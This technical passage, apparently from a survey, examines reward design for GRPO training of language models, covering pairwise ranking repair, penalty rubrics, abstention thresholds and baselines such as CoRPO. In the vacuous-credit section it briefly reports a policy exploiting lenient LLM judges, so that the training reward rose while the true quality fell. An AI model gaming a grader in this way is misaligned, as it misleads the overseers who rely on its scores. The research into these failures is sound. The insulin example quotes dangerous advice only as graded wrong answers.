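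Wang and colleagues repair cycles by asking the judge about each pair several times and looking for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, a method known as the Kemeny rule. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, fewer than any other. Finding the best order is slow for large groups, so they use a shortcut that accepts the clearest preferences first and drops any later one that would create a cycle. In this example, the shortcut gives the same order.

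The repaired order is more consistent than the judge's verdicts. It ranks A two places above C, although the judge preferred C when comparing them directly. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, A gets +1.22 and C gets −1.22. The unrepaired majority verdicts would have given both zero.

### Fixed reference answers

Ranks can recover some of the absolute level if the opponents stay the same throughout training. *Tournament Style RL* (2026) collects a small set of reference answers of varying quality before training and ranks them. Each new response then meets every reference answer, and its reward is the share of matches that it wins:

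$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ a_k],$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the reference answers. The method did better than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs without knowing their origin agreed. An occasional mistake by the judge also does limited damage, because one wrong verdict changes the reward by only $1/n$.

Suppose there are four reference answers with rubric scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge is always right. The four excellent responses from the first table beat all of them and get a reward of 1 each. Of the four poor responses, only the first beats any reference answer, so the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. The group averages are 1 and about 0.06, whereas ranking within the group gave both groups an average of 0.5. A rising average now shows that the responses are improving, at least as measured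 by the judge.

The restored level is coarse, though, because $n$ reference answers allow only $n+1$ possible rewards, and responses that fall between the same two references tie. The responses in the excellent group now all get the same reward, so the group produces no update. The difference between two rewards also depends on how many references lie between the responses, so a gap of 0.25 can mean a small or a large difference in quality.

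Even if the reward restores information about the group's overall answer quality, GRPO removes it from the update by subtracting the group's average reward. This information can affect training only if the trainer uses a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, such as a fixed pass mark. Otherwise it is useful mainly for monitoring.

The current policy writes ArenaRL's anchor, so the anchor improves along with the other responses and does not restore information about their absolute quality. Wang and colleagues instead take their anchors from a fixed reference policy. Across five benchmarks, two judge sizes and two types of policy, ranking against these anchors did better than ranking within the group in 16 of 20 comparisons, though all but one of the differences were 2 points or less. They attribute the advantage to the stability of the fixed anchors.

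They also present anchors as needing less computation, but this is true only with very few anchors. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the gain in their tests, but comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of responses takes 28. Using 256 anchors brought no further improvement and sometimes did slightly worse, perhaps because many were redundant.

A fixed set can also become too easy. *Writing-Zero* (2025) considered using a strong response from an earlier group as the reference, but found that it soon fell behind the improving policy. The method instead compares each response with a randomly chosen member of its own group, which keeps the opponent current but removes the fixed standard. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), Zhao, Zhen and colleagues have the policy compete against a changing pool of opponent models. As the opponents get stronger, the policy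 can improve while its win rate stays the same, so the win rate alone is again not a measure of progress.

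## Grading by penalties

A ranking can place one harmful answer above another without recording that both are harmful. Penalty-based grading records the harm by subtracting points for stated faults, so a harmful answer can score lower than one that does nothing. Whether this difference affects the training update depends on the lowest score the scale allows and on the scores of the other answers in the group.

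### Faults, weights and the meaning of zero

The designer of a penalty scale lists faults, weights each by severity, and decides what a score of zero means. Under the July rubric, a response earns 2 of the 10 points by not claiming that the Earth is nearer the Sun in July. An empty response therefore scores 0.2, while response D, which makes only the false claim, scores 0. If the rubric instead deducts 2 points for the claim and the remaining criteria are worth 8, the empty response scores 0 and D scores −0.25, so zero means that a response neither helps nor misleads.

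GRPO treats the two versions alike. Let $P$ be the total of the positive points, $N$ the total of the fault points, $a$ the positive points that a response earns and $f$ the fault points that it incurs. The two scores are

$$\frac{a+N-f}{P+N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a-f}{P}.$$

Both increase linearly with $a-f$, so they give the same advantages after GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. The choice between them matters when a later rule treats zero as special, as a floor does, or when the trainer adds another reward.

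Faults also have to be distinct from omissions. A response that leaves out something useful already misses the points for it, so a penalty would count the omission twice. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new criteria during training, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Its instructions restrict negative criteria to active errors, such as giving dangerous advice, and rule out the form "fails to do X".

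### A floor at zero

Suppose a person with diabetes asks how to store insulin, and the policy writes three flawed answers. The vague answer tells the person to ask a pharmacist and adds some unrelated tips about diet. The mixed answer correctly warns against sunlight but claims that freezing does no harm. The dangerous answer repeats the claim about freezing and advises skipping doses when in doubt. A rubric with invented weights might grade them like this:

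| Criterion | Points | Vague | Mixed | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct temperatures and storage times | +6 | no | no | no |
| Warns against sunlight and heat | +4 | no | yes | no |
| Adds unrelated advice | −2 | yes | no | no |
| Claims that freezing does no harm | −8 | no | yes | yes |
| Advises skipping doses when in doubt | −10 | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **−2** | **−4** | **−18** |

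Dividing by the 10 positive points gives rewards of −0.2, −0.4 and −1.8. The group average is −0.8, so the advantages before rescaling are +0.6, +0.4 and −1.0. The update therefore strongly discourages the dangerous answer.

If rewards can't go below zero, all three become 0. Sending the person to a pharmacist then earns the same reward as telling them to skip insulin, and the group produces no update. The hybrid reward of Ahmadi and colleagues has such a floor, and 37.8% of their 6,000 responses received a reward of zero.

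A floor also keeps one extremely low score from distorting the rest of a group. Suppose a fourth answer meets both positive criteria but adds unrelated advice, for a reward of 0.8. Without a floor, the dangerous answer pulls the group average down to −0.4, and the vague answer gets an advantage of +0.2 although it is useless. With a floor at zero, the good answer gets +0.6 and each of the others −0.2. A floor at −0.5 is a compromise that lowers the probability of every failure, with larger reductions for worse ones. The advantages become +0.88 for the good answer, −0.13 for the vague one, −0.33 for the mixed one and −0.43 for the dangerous one.

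Some evaluations deliberately allow scores below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. Experts fixed the positive criteria before seeing any answers, then added penalties for the errors in each answer. The team allows negative scores because it considers a wrong answer padded with fabrications actively misleading, not just unhelpful.

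Ten of the 124 answers scored below zero, the lowest at −44.8%. That answer came from GPT-5.6, and raising its score to zero would lift the model's average from 52.6% to 54.0%. GPT-5.6 trailed the leading model, Kimi K3, by only half a point, so a floor of zero can affect a close comparison between models even when few scores are negative.

### Three ways to count a fault

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has some criteria with positive points and others with negative points. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on it to study grading errors, and divided the net points by the total positive points, as in the insulin example. This keeps all the differences between bad answers. But the lowest possible score is $-N/P$ (−2 for the insulin rubric), so scores can fall much further below zero on a rubric with a long list of faults than on one with a short list.

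*EvoRubric* keeps every rubric within the same limits by dividing by whichever total is larger:

$$F=\frac{a-f}{\max(P,N)}.$$

The result always lies between −1 and 1. In the insulin example, the divisor is 20, so the three flawed answers score −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9. Their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. But a perfect answer scores only 0.5, because the rubric has twice as many fault points as positive ones. If this score were the only reward, GRPO's division by the spread would cancel the effect of the divisor. The divisor matters in *EvoRubric* because the trainer adds up scores from fixed and newly written criteria, and a rubric with heavy penalties gives its positive criteria less influence on the sum.

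A veto is stricter than either method. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. Half of the reward comes from the final answer and half from a rubric, with format rewarded separately. If the judge confirms a pitfall listed in the rubric, the response loses both halves, whether the pitfall's weight is −1 or −2.

If every fault in the insulin rubric triggers a veto, the designs compare as follows:

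| Design | Vague | Mixed | Dangerous | Good, with unrelated advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by positive points | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a floor at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Divide by the larger total | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Veto for any fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto gives every faulty answer the same score, even if one is otherwise good and another is dangerous. It therefore suits only faults that make an answer worthless regardless of what else it contains. But it prevents a response from offsetting a serious fault with easy points, which was the weakness of the weighted sums in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

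False alarms also do more harm under a veto. If a rubric lists three pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, about 14% of clean answers lose all their points. With subtracted penalties, each false alarm would subtract only the weight of that fault. The judge in *V-Rubrics* receives the response and the criterion but not the image, so it cannot detect when a criterion misdescribes the image.

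Adding rubrics to an answer-only reward raised the average score on a set of general and academic benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74, and to 68.04 when each criterion had its own advantage. Tian and colleagues did not vary the veto in this comparison, so the gain is not evidence for or against it. The answer-only and rubric runs also used different batch sizes.

### Right, abstain or wrong

The simplest penalty scale has three outcomes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. If the policy would be right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

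$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason language models make confident false claims. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

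To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, they set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering then becomes

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in each question. Without it, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each be better under some penalty, and no model is best under every penalty unless it is always right. Training with a fixed penalty has the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of $\lambda$ trains a policy for only one threshold.

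GRPO can apply this threshold without ever asking the policy for its confidence. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $c$ right answers, $w$ wrong ones and some abstentions. The average reward is $(c-\lambda w)/G$, so each abstention has an advantage of

$$\frac{\lambda w-c}{G}.$$

This is positive when the share of attempted answers that are right, $c/(c+w)$, is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The group's success rate replaces $p$.

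The threshold shifts if the grader makes mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a grader that requires an exact match can reject a valid answer because it is missing from the reference list. If the grader rejects a share $e$ of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p>t/(1-e)$. High penalties therefore require an especially accurate grader. With $e=0.1$, an intended threshold of 50% becomes 56%, but an intended threshold of 90% becomes 100%, so the policy never gains by answering, even when it is certain.

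### Two-valued and three-valued rewards in TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the three-valued reward with a penalty of 1. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions. Their binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, both get −1 under the binary reward, but the abstention has the higher advantage under the three-valued reward.

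The table gives the average percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers over four sets of questions. In some of the tests, the model received retrieved documents.

| Model and setting | Binary: right / abstained / wrong | Three-valued: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 |
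| Qwen, no documents | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 29 to 58 points and right answers by 6 to 10. For Llama with documents, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 52% to 70%.

Wei and colleagues compare the methods by "truthfulness", the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The three-valued reward trains for exactly this measure, which partly explains its lead of 21 to 48 points. But the three-valued policy still scores higher in all four rows if the penalty for a wrong answer is reduced to as little as 0.3 points. The binary policy is better only if the penalty is very small.

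They also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $b$ points and a wrong answer costs 1, answering pays when $p>(1+b)/2$. The results are for Llama with documents on CRAG, one of the four sets:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

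Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. If the new abstentions simply replaced answers, 63% of those answers would have been right, which fits a threshold that rose from 50% to 75%. For the step from −0.5 to 0, the figure is 13%, below the expected 25% to 50%, so the policies follow the formula only roughly.

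Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the highest truthfulness score, 37.2, but their measure gives no points for abstaining. If the test also gave half a point for each abstention, the policy trained with +0.5 for abstaining would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

### Severity weights as confidence thresholds

The same calculation applies to each statement in a long answer. If a statement earns $u$ points when it is right and costs $v$ when it is wrong, including it raises the expected score only when the policy is right with a probability above

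$$\frac{v}{u+v}.$$

If correct storage advice earns 6 points and wrong advice loses 8, giving the advice raises the expected score only when the policy is more than 57% confident that it is correct. Doubling the penalty to 16 raises that threshold to 73%. A designer who picks severity weights by feel is therefore also setting these thresholds, probably without knowing it, and weights that are too high teach the policy to leave out useful advice.

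Ideally a penalty would match the harm the error is likely to cause, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Existing methods mostly control how the weights are ordered or how much they vary. *MetaRubric* has four severity classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and adjusts their weights during training as the policy's errors change. Among comparable criteria, it never gives a less severe class more weight than a more severe one. Guan and colleagues lower the reward for writing a rubric when more than 60% of its criteria have weights of the same size.

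Neither rule determines how many small merits should make up for one serious fault. If the weights of the four classes were 1, 2, 3 and 4, four nice-to-have details would offset one contraindication. Calibrating the weights would require fitting them to outside evidence, such as clinicians' choices between an answer with one serious fault and one with several minor faults.

### Empty answers and credit without evidence

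A response with no content has no factual errors to penalize. In the insulin example, a bare "ask your pharmacist" would score 0, higher than all three flawed answers. That ranking is reasonable if the policy can't produce a better answer. But if it can produce a good answer only occasionally, the referral may have the higher expected score, and training will then favor the referral before the policy has learned to produce good answers more often.

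An error rate alone can be misleading, because a model that rarely answers will make few errors. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that uses supervised training rather than penalties to teach a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems, R-Tuning had the lowest error rate of the five methods, 6.4%. But the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before this training. The three-valued policy solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

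Positive criteria can discourage evasive answers only if the judge withholds points for missing content. Fan and Yoon found that judges often award the points anyway, an error they call "vacuous credit". In one case, a patient asked how often to attend checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

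To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, deleted everything that met a particular criterion but left the general statements. As a control, it made a second version of each response without the general statements but with the required content. Two judges then graded both versions:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general statements |
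|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judges had depended on the required content, the rates in the first column would be close to zero. Some of the credit may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 left traces of the content, but such traces are unlikely to explain rates of 70% to 82%.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each judge. The training reward rose, while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed, which lowers the scores throughout but doesn't explain why they fell during training.

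Vacuous credit can also reverse an update. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.2 of the second response's reward is for content it doesn't contain. The correct rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, so the update reinforces the worse response.

In *MetaRubric*, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion, one each for whether the response meets the criterion, contains the required content, and is supported by the available evidence. Only the lowest score counts. A separate small model then tries to answer factual questions using only the response, and its accuracy adds to the reward.

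The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with an unchanged judge. The method also rewrites criteria and changes weights during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the evidence check alone. It clips the rubric score at zero, so answers whose faults outweigh their merits all get zero for that part of the reward.

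Checking for evidence works for criteria that require content, but an empty response still passes a criterion that only requires avoiding a fault, because it does avoid the fault. A rubric that lists mostly faults therefore needs enough positive points for an answer to score higher than an empty response.

### When the whole group shares the penalty

However carefully a designer chooses a penalty, it has no effect on GRPO's update if every response in the group incurs it. Suppose four answers to the insulin question all claim that freezing does no harm, which costs each of them 8 points. One also warns against sunlight, one adds unrelated advice, and two contain nothing else that affects the score:

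| Answer | Reward with the penalty | Reward without it | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against sunlight | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.35 |
| Nothing else | −0.8 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Nothing else | −0.8 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Adds unrelated advice | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

The penalty lowers all four rewards by the same 0.8, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, and it would still cancel at 80 points instead of 8. The remaining gaps come entirely from minor criteria, and dividing by the group's spread enlarges them. The update then makes the answer with the sunlight warning more likely, including its claim about freezing.

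The effect of a penalty fades gradually as a fault becomes more common. If $k$ of the $G$ responses commit a fault that lowers the reward by $v$, the penalty adds

$$-v\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$$

to the advantage of each response with the fault and $+v\,k/G$ to the advantage of each response without it. In a group of eight, a response that is alone in committing the fault gets a push of $-0.875v$. If seven commit it, each of them gets only $-0.125v$, while the one clean response gets $+0.875v$. If all eight commit it, nothing is left.

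Calculating a separate advantage for each criterion, as *V-Rubrics* does, doesn't help when all responses share a fault, because a criterion on which they all score the same contributes no gradient. *EvoRubric* leaves previously written criteria out of the current score when they don't separate the responses. It removes those on which every response does well, and it drops the oldest ones when the list for a question exceeds ten. A fault that all responses share can therefore stay on the list for a time and count again if some responses later avoid it.

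With a floor or a veto, the four answers about freezing would usually all score zero. The update would no longer reinforce the one with the sunlight warning, but it still would not discourage the false claim.

The three-valued reward has the same limit. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and none is an abstention, they all receive the same reward. A policy that abstains on a question 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong produces such a group 85% of the time. The penalty for errors can train it to abstain only through the other 15% of groups, and if the policy never abstains on that question, no group will contain an abstention to compare with the wrong answers. The shared penalty can affect the update directly only if the baseline does not fall along with the group's rewards.

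## Baselines that do not follow the group

When the baseline is a pass mark of 0 instead of the group average, the four failed answers with scores of −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 have advantages equal to their scores. The update therefore discourages all four, the worst one most. A penalty that every response incurs also lowers every advantage, because the baseline no longer falls with the rewards.

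The policy won't necessarily abandon all four answers, because a pass mark is a constant and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. If the policy can write only these four, the −0.7 answer still becomes more likely on average. A pass mark guarantees only that a failed answer's own sample never pushes its probability up.

The price is noise. For a prompt with expected reward $J$, the average squared advantage under a constant baseline $b$ is

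$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(r)+(b-J)^2.$$

In the example, the mean squared advantage is 0.0125 with a baseline at the expected reward of −0.85, and 0.735, or 59 times as much, with a baseline of 0. Training with a baseline of 0 therefore needs far more samples to learn the same slight preference for the better failures. Li and colleagues explain that long responses make the problem worse, because noise from individual tokens accumulates over a response and the advantage multiplies the total.

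A pass mark also becomes too low as the policy improves. Once most answers score well above the mark, nearly every sample gets a positive advantage. In bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues, policies trained with such a low baseline could settle early on a mediocre action.

### The larger of two baselines

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, a paper they revised in 2026, combine the pass mark with the group average. Their method, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), uses the baseline

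$$b=\max(c,\;\bar r),$$

where $c$ is the pass mark and $\bar r$ the group's average reward. While the average is below the mark, the baseline stays at the mark and every failure gets a negative advantage. Once the average reaches the mark, CoRPO subtracts the average as GRPO does. Failures still get negative advantages, and so do acceptable responses that score below the group's average.

Garg and Venkatesh tested CoRPO on a verifier, a model that judges other models' answers. The verifier reads a problem with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and gives each a score of −2, −1, 1 or 2 for how likely it is to be correct. The reward depends on the right solution's score minus the wrong one's:

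- a difference of 3 or 4 earns 1;
- a difference of 1 or 2 earns 0.5;
- a difference from −2 to 0 earns −1;
- a difference of −3 or −4 earns −2.

A confident error therefore costs twice as much as a hesitant one. With a pass mark of 0, three possible groups of eight give these advantages, before any division by the spread:

| Rewards in the group | Group average | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
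| seven −1, one −2 | −1.13 | +0.13, −0.88 | −1, −2 |
| one 1, one 0.5, six −1 | −0.56 | +1.56, +1.06, −0.44 | +1, +0.5, −1 |
| four 1, three 0.5, one −1 | +0.56 | +0.44, −0.06, −1.56 | +0.44, −0.06, −1.56 |

In the first group, GRPO reinforces seven wrong verdicts because the eighth is worse. In the second, CoRPO lowers the probability of the failures more than GRPO does and raises that of the rare successes less. In the third, the two methods have the same effect, shifting a little probability from the three hesitant but correct verdicts to the confident ones.

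### Choosing the pass mark

Garg and Venkatesh chose a baseline of 0 because the difference between the scores is positive when the verdict is correct. Any baseline above −1 and up to 0.5 would separate the same passes from the same failures, but it would change how strongly training reinforces or discourages each verdict. With a baseline of 0.5, a hesitant correct verdict has an advantage of 0 and a hesitant error has an advantage of −1.5. With a baseline of −0.9, those advantages become 1.4 and −0.1.

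The mark also determines when CoRPO starts to compare responses with their peers, because the group's average must first reach it. With a mark of 0 and equal confidence in every verdict, at least two thirds of the verdicts must be right, which means six out of eight. With a mark of −0.9, one right verdict and seven wrong ones would be enough if all eight had low confidence.

A fixed pass mark keeps the same meaning when a program checks the answers, but it may not when a language model judges them. If the judge becomes stricter and scores every response 0.2 lower, the group average also drops by 0.2, so the advantages in GRPO don't change. With a fixed pass mark as the baseline, every advantage drops by 0.2, and some acceptable responses now fall below the mark.

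### How much bias the maximum adds

Because CoRPO takes the maximum, its baseline depends on the response's own reward, unlike a constant pass mark. GRPO's average depends on that reward too, but this dependence only rescales the update by a constant, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes.

Under CoRPO, a response's own reward only sometimes changes its baseline. Suppose the other seven rewards in a group of eight sum to −0.5. A response with a reward of 1 raises the group average, and therefore its baseline, to 0.06, so its advantage is 0.94. A response with a reward of −1 leaves the baseline at 0, so its advantage is −1. The gap between the two advantages is 1.94, compared with 2 under a constant pass mark and 1.75 under GRPO.

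In general, the average CoRPO update is the one that an unbiased method would make if each reward $r$ were replaced by

$$\tilde r=r-\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(c,\frac{r+S}{G}\right)\right],$$

where $S$ is the sum of the other rewards in the group of $G$. Raising $r$ raises the subtracted term by at most $1/G$ as much. The order of the responses therefore never changes, and in groups of eight the gap between two responses shrinks by at most an eighth.

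Garg and Venkatesh accept this bias because they want the baseline to reflect absolute quality as well as the average. They measured it by sampling 128 responses to each of 80 tasks and comparing the averages with baselines from groups of eight. GRPO overestimated the advantage in nearly half of the samples, as expected from an estimate that errs equally in both directions. CoRPO never overestimated it on medium and hard tasks, because its baseline was always at or above the true average. On easy tasks, where the true average usually exceeds the pass mark, replacing an unusually low group average with the pass mark brought the baseline closer to the true average and reduced the error by 30%.

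*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) enforces the sign more directly, by adjusting the advantages after the group calculation so that correct answers always get positive values and incorrect ones always get negative values. Because the adjustment depends on whether each response is correct, it is not a baseline, and the limit of an eighth does not apply to it.

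### What the verifier experiments found

In one batch from early in GRPO training, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts, 18% of responses failed but still had a positive advantage. Both versions of the paper give this figure, but the first used scores from 0 to 10 with a continuous reward and the second used the four rewards above, so it is unclear which reward produced it. Some of these positive advantages may be correct, because on a hard enough prompt even the ideal update favors the best failures.

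For the main comparison, Garg and Venkatesh trained Qwen3-8B with each method, once on coding problems and once on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the verifier judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) and its average accuracy over the 16 attempts (mean@16):

| Trained on | Tested on | pass@16, GRPO | pass@16, CoRPO | mean@16, GRPO | mean@16, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
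| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and Venkatesh conclude that it generalizes better, but they report no repeated runs or significance tests. The mathematics test has 157 pairs, so the lead of 90.1 to 88.8 is about two pairs, and a score near 89% has a standard error of 2.5 points. The coding test, with 196 pairs, is not much larger. Other settings mattered more than the baseline. At 200 training steps, removing weight decay raised CoRPO's pass@16 on coding from 83 to 89.

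Pass@16 is also an odd measure for a choice between two solutions. A verifier that picked both scores at random would score the right solution higher 37.5% of the time and would succeed at least once in 16 attempts on more than 99.9% of pairs. A higher pass@16 can therefore mean that the verifier is less consistent. Average accuracy is safer, and CoRPO raised it by 1.5 and 0.2 points on the other subject.

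CoRPO learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, it had a pass@16 of 75.6 on hard coding problems, compared with 87.0 for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO scored 80.9 and GRPO 81.7. The group average was the baseline for about 30% of samples at the start, and this share rose to 80% as the verifier improved.

CoRPO's results also depended on the coarse scale. Its average accuracy on coding was 56% with the four-point scale, but 37% when the verifier gave scores from 0 to 10. Garg and Venkatesh attribute the difference to the small gaps that partial credit produced on the finer scale, which weakened the updates.

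In these runs, Garg and Venkatesh discarded every group with uniform rewards, which partly works against CoRPO's purpose. Under GRPO this loses no training signal, since all the advantages in such a group are zero. But if all eight responses in a group score −1, CoRPO would make them all less likely, and the filter prevents that.

Suppose a prompt has no successes, 90% of the responses score −1 and 10% score −2, and each kind of response has its own logit. If every group counts, CoRPO raises the logit of the −1 responses by 0.09 on average, because they score higher than the other failures. Filtering out uniform groups, where all responses score the same, raises that average to 0.13. GRPO's average is 0.08 with or without the filter. With the filter, CoRPO therefore reinforces the more common failure about 1.7 times as fast as GRPO does, even though CoRPO never gives a failure a positive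 advantage.

The first version of the paper also reports results for a constant pass mark. On coding pairs, it did worse than GRPO when the right solution came first and better when it came second. A change in the model's preference for one position could also produce this pattern. The constant mark did better than GRPO on tasks unlike those in training. Garg and Venkatesh object that it reinforces merely acceptable answers along with excellent ones. On average, training still shifts probability from the acceptable answers to the excellent ones, but a noisy run may settle on an acceptable answer first. CoRPO's rising baseline makes that less likely.

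### A running estimate for each prompt

A baseline can also ignore the current group without holding the policy to a standard. In Single-stream Policy Optimization, Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the policy's expected reward on each prompt. Before training, the policy answers every prompt eight times, and the share of right answers becomes the first estimate. After that, each visit to a prompt produces only one response. Its advantage is the reward $r$ minus the old estimate $\hat v$, and only then does the trainer update the estimate:

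$$\hat v_{\text{new}}=\hat v+\frac{r-\hat v}{\rho N+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of past responses behind the estimate, and $\rho$ is a forgetting factor between 0.875 and 0.96. $\rho$ is smaller when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt, so old results fade faster. The estimate reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 responses. The advantage uses the estimate from before the update, so the baseline does not depend on the response and adds no bias. The trainer then rescales the advantages over the whole batch.

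A running estimate corrects the error that arises when a small group contains none of the rare successes. In the earlier example with a 10% success rate, an accurate estimate would give the −0.7 answer its ideal advantage of −0.035 every time, not just on average over many groups.

If the policy never succeeds, however, the estimate sinks to the level of the failures. Suppose it starts at 0, the policy then fails every time with an average score of −0.85, and the trainer forgets as fast as the method allows:

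| Failures so far | Estimate | Advantage of a −0.7 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| 13 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| 24 | −0.82 | +0.12 |

At first the estimate works like a pass mark, but after about 13 failures the best failure is scored much as it would be against a group average. With pass/fail rewards of 1 and 0, the estimate starts at 0 for a prompt that the policy fails in all eight initial attempts. Before the rescaling, further failures then have an advantage of 0 and a first success has an advantage of +1.

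Xu and Ding also sample such prompts less often. They draw each prompt with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$, so a prompt with an estimate of 0 comes up one eleventh as often as one with an estimate of 0.5. This saves computation but leaves the estimates for the hardest prompts unchecked for the longest time.

An outdated pass-rate estimate adds noise but no bias. If the policy's pass rate on a prompt has risen from 10% to 50% since the prompt was last sampled, a right answer gets +0.9 instead of +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.1 instead of −0.5. The average squared advantage rises from 0.25 to 0.41, while the average direction of the update stays the same. Until the estimate catches up, the low baseline also reinforces whatever succeeds first.

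Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using 2,048 responses per batch for both their method and GRPO. On five competitions, taking the most common of 32 answers gave 63.8% accuracy with their method and 60.4% with GRPO. Average single-answer accuracy was nearly equal, at 56.0% and 55.7%. Their method used 2,048 prompts per batch and GRPO used 256, so part of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts. The share of GRPO's responses in uniform groups rose from about 60% to over 80%.

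In smaller runs, removing the estimate severely reduced accuracy, and skipping the eight initial attempts made early training unstable and lowered the final score. The method also beat A*-PO, which computes its estimates before training and never updates them. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated estimates, because A*-PO also estimates the reward of an ideal policy instead of the current one and trains with a different objective.

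The main practical limit is that the estimate for one prompt gives no information about a new one. Choi and colleagues object that the initial attempts take too much compute for large collections of prompts, where the policy may see most prompts only once. *BASIS* (2026) reduces the need to revisit prompts by sharing information across all the prompts in a batch. After an initial round of offline estimates, it used one response per prompt during training, and its baselines had a lower mean squared error than baselines computed from eight responses per prompt.

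### Learned value functions

A value function, or critic, can estimate the expected reward on a prompt that the policy has never answered, because it learns from similar prompts. In *S3AC* (2026), a critic's estimates tracked the average rewards that a 35-billion-parameter policy earned on different prompts. Training with that critic stayed stable with one response per prompt.

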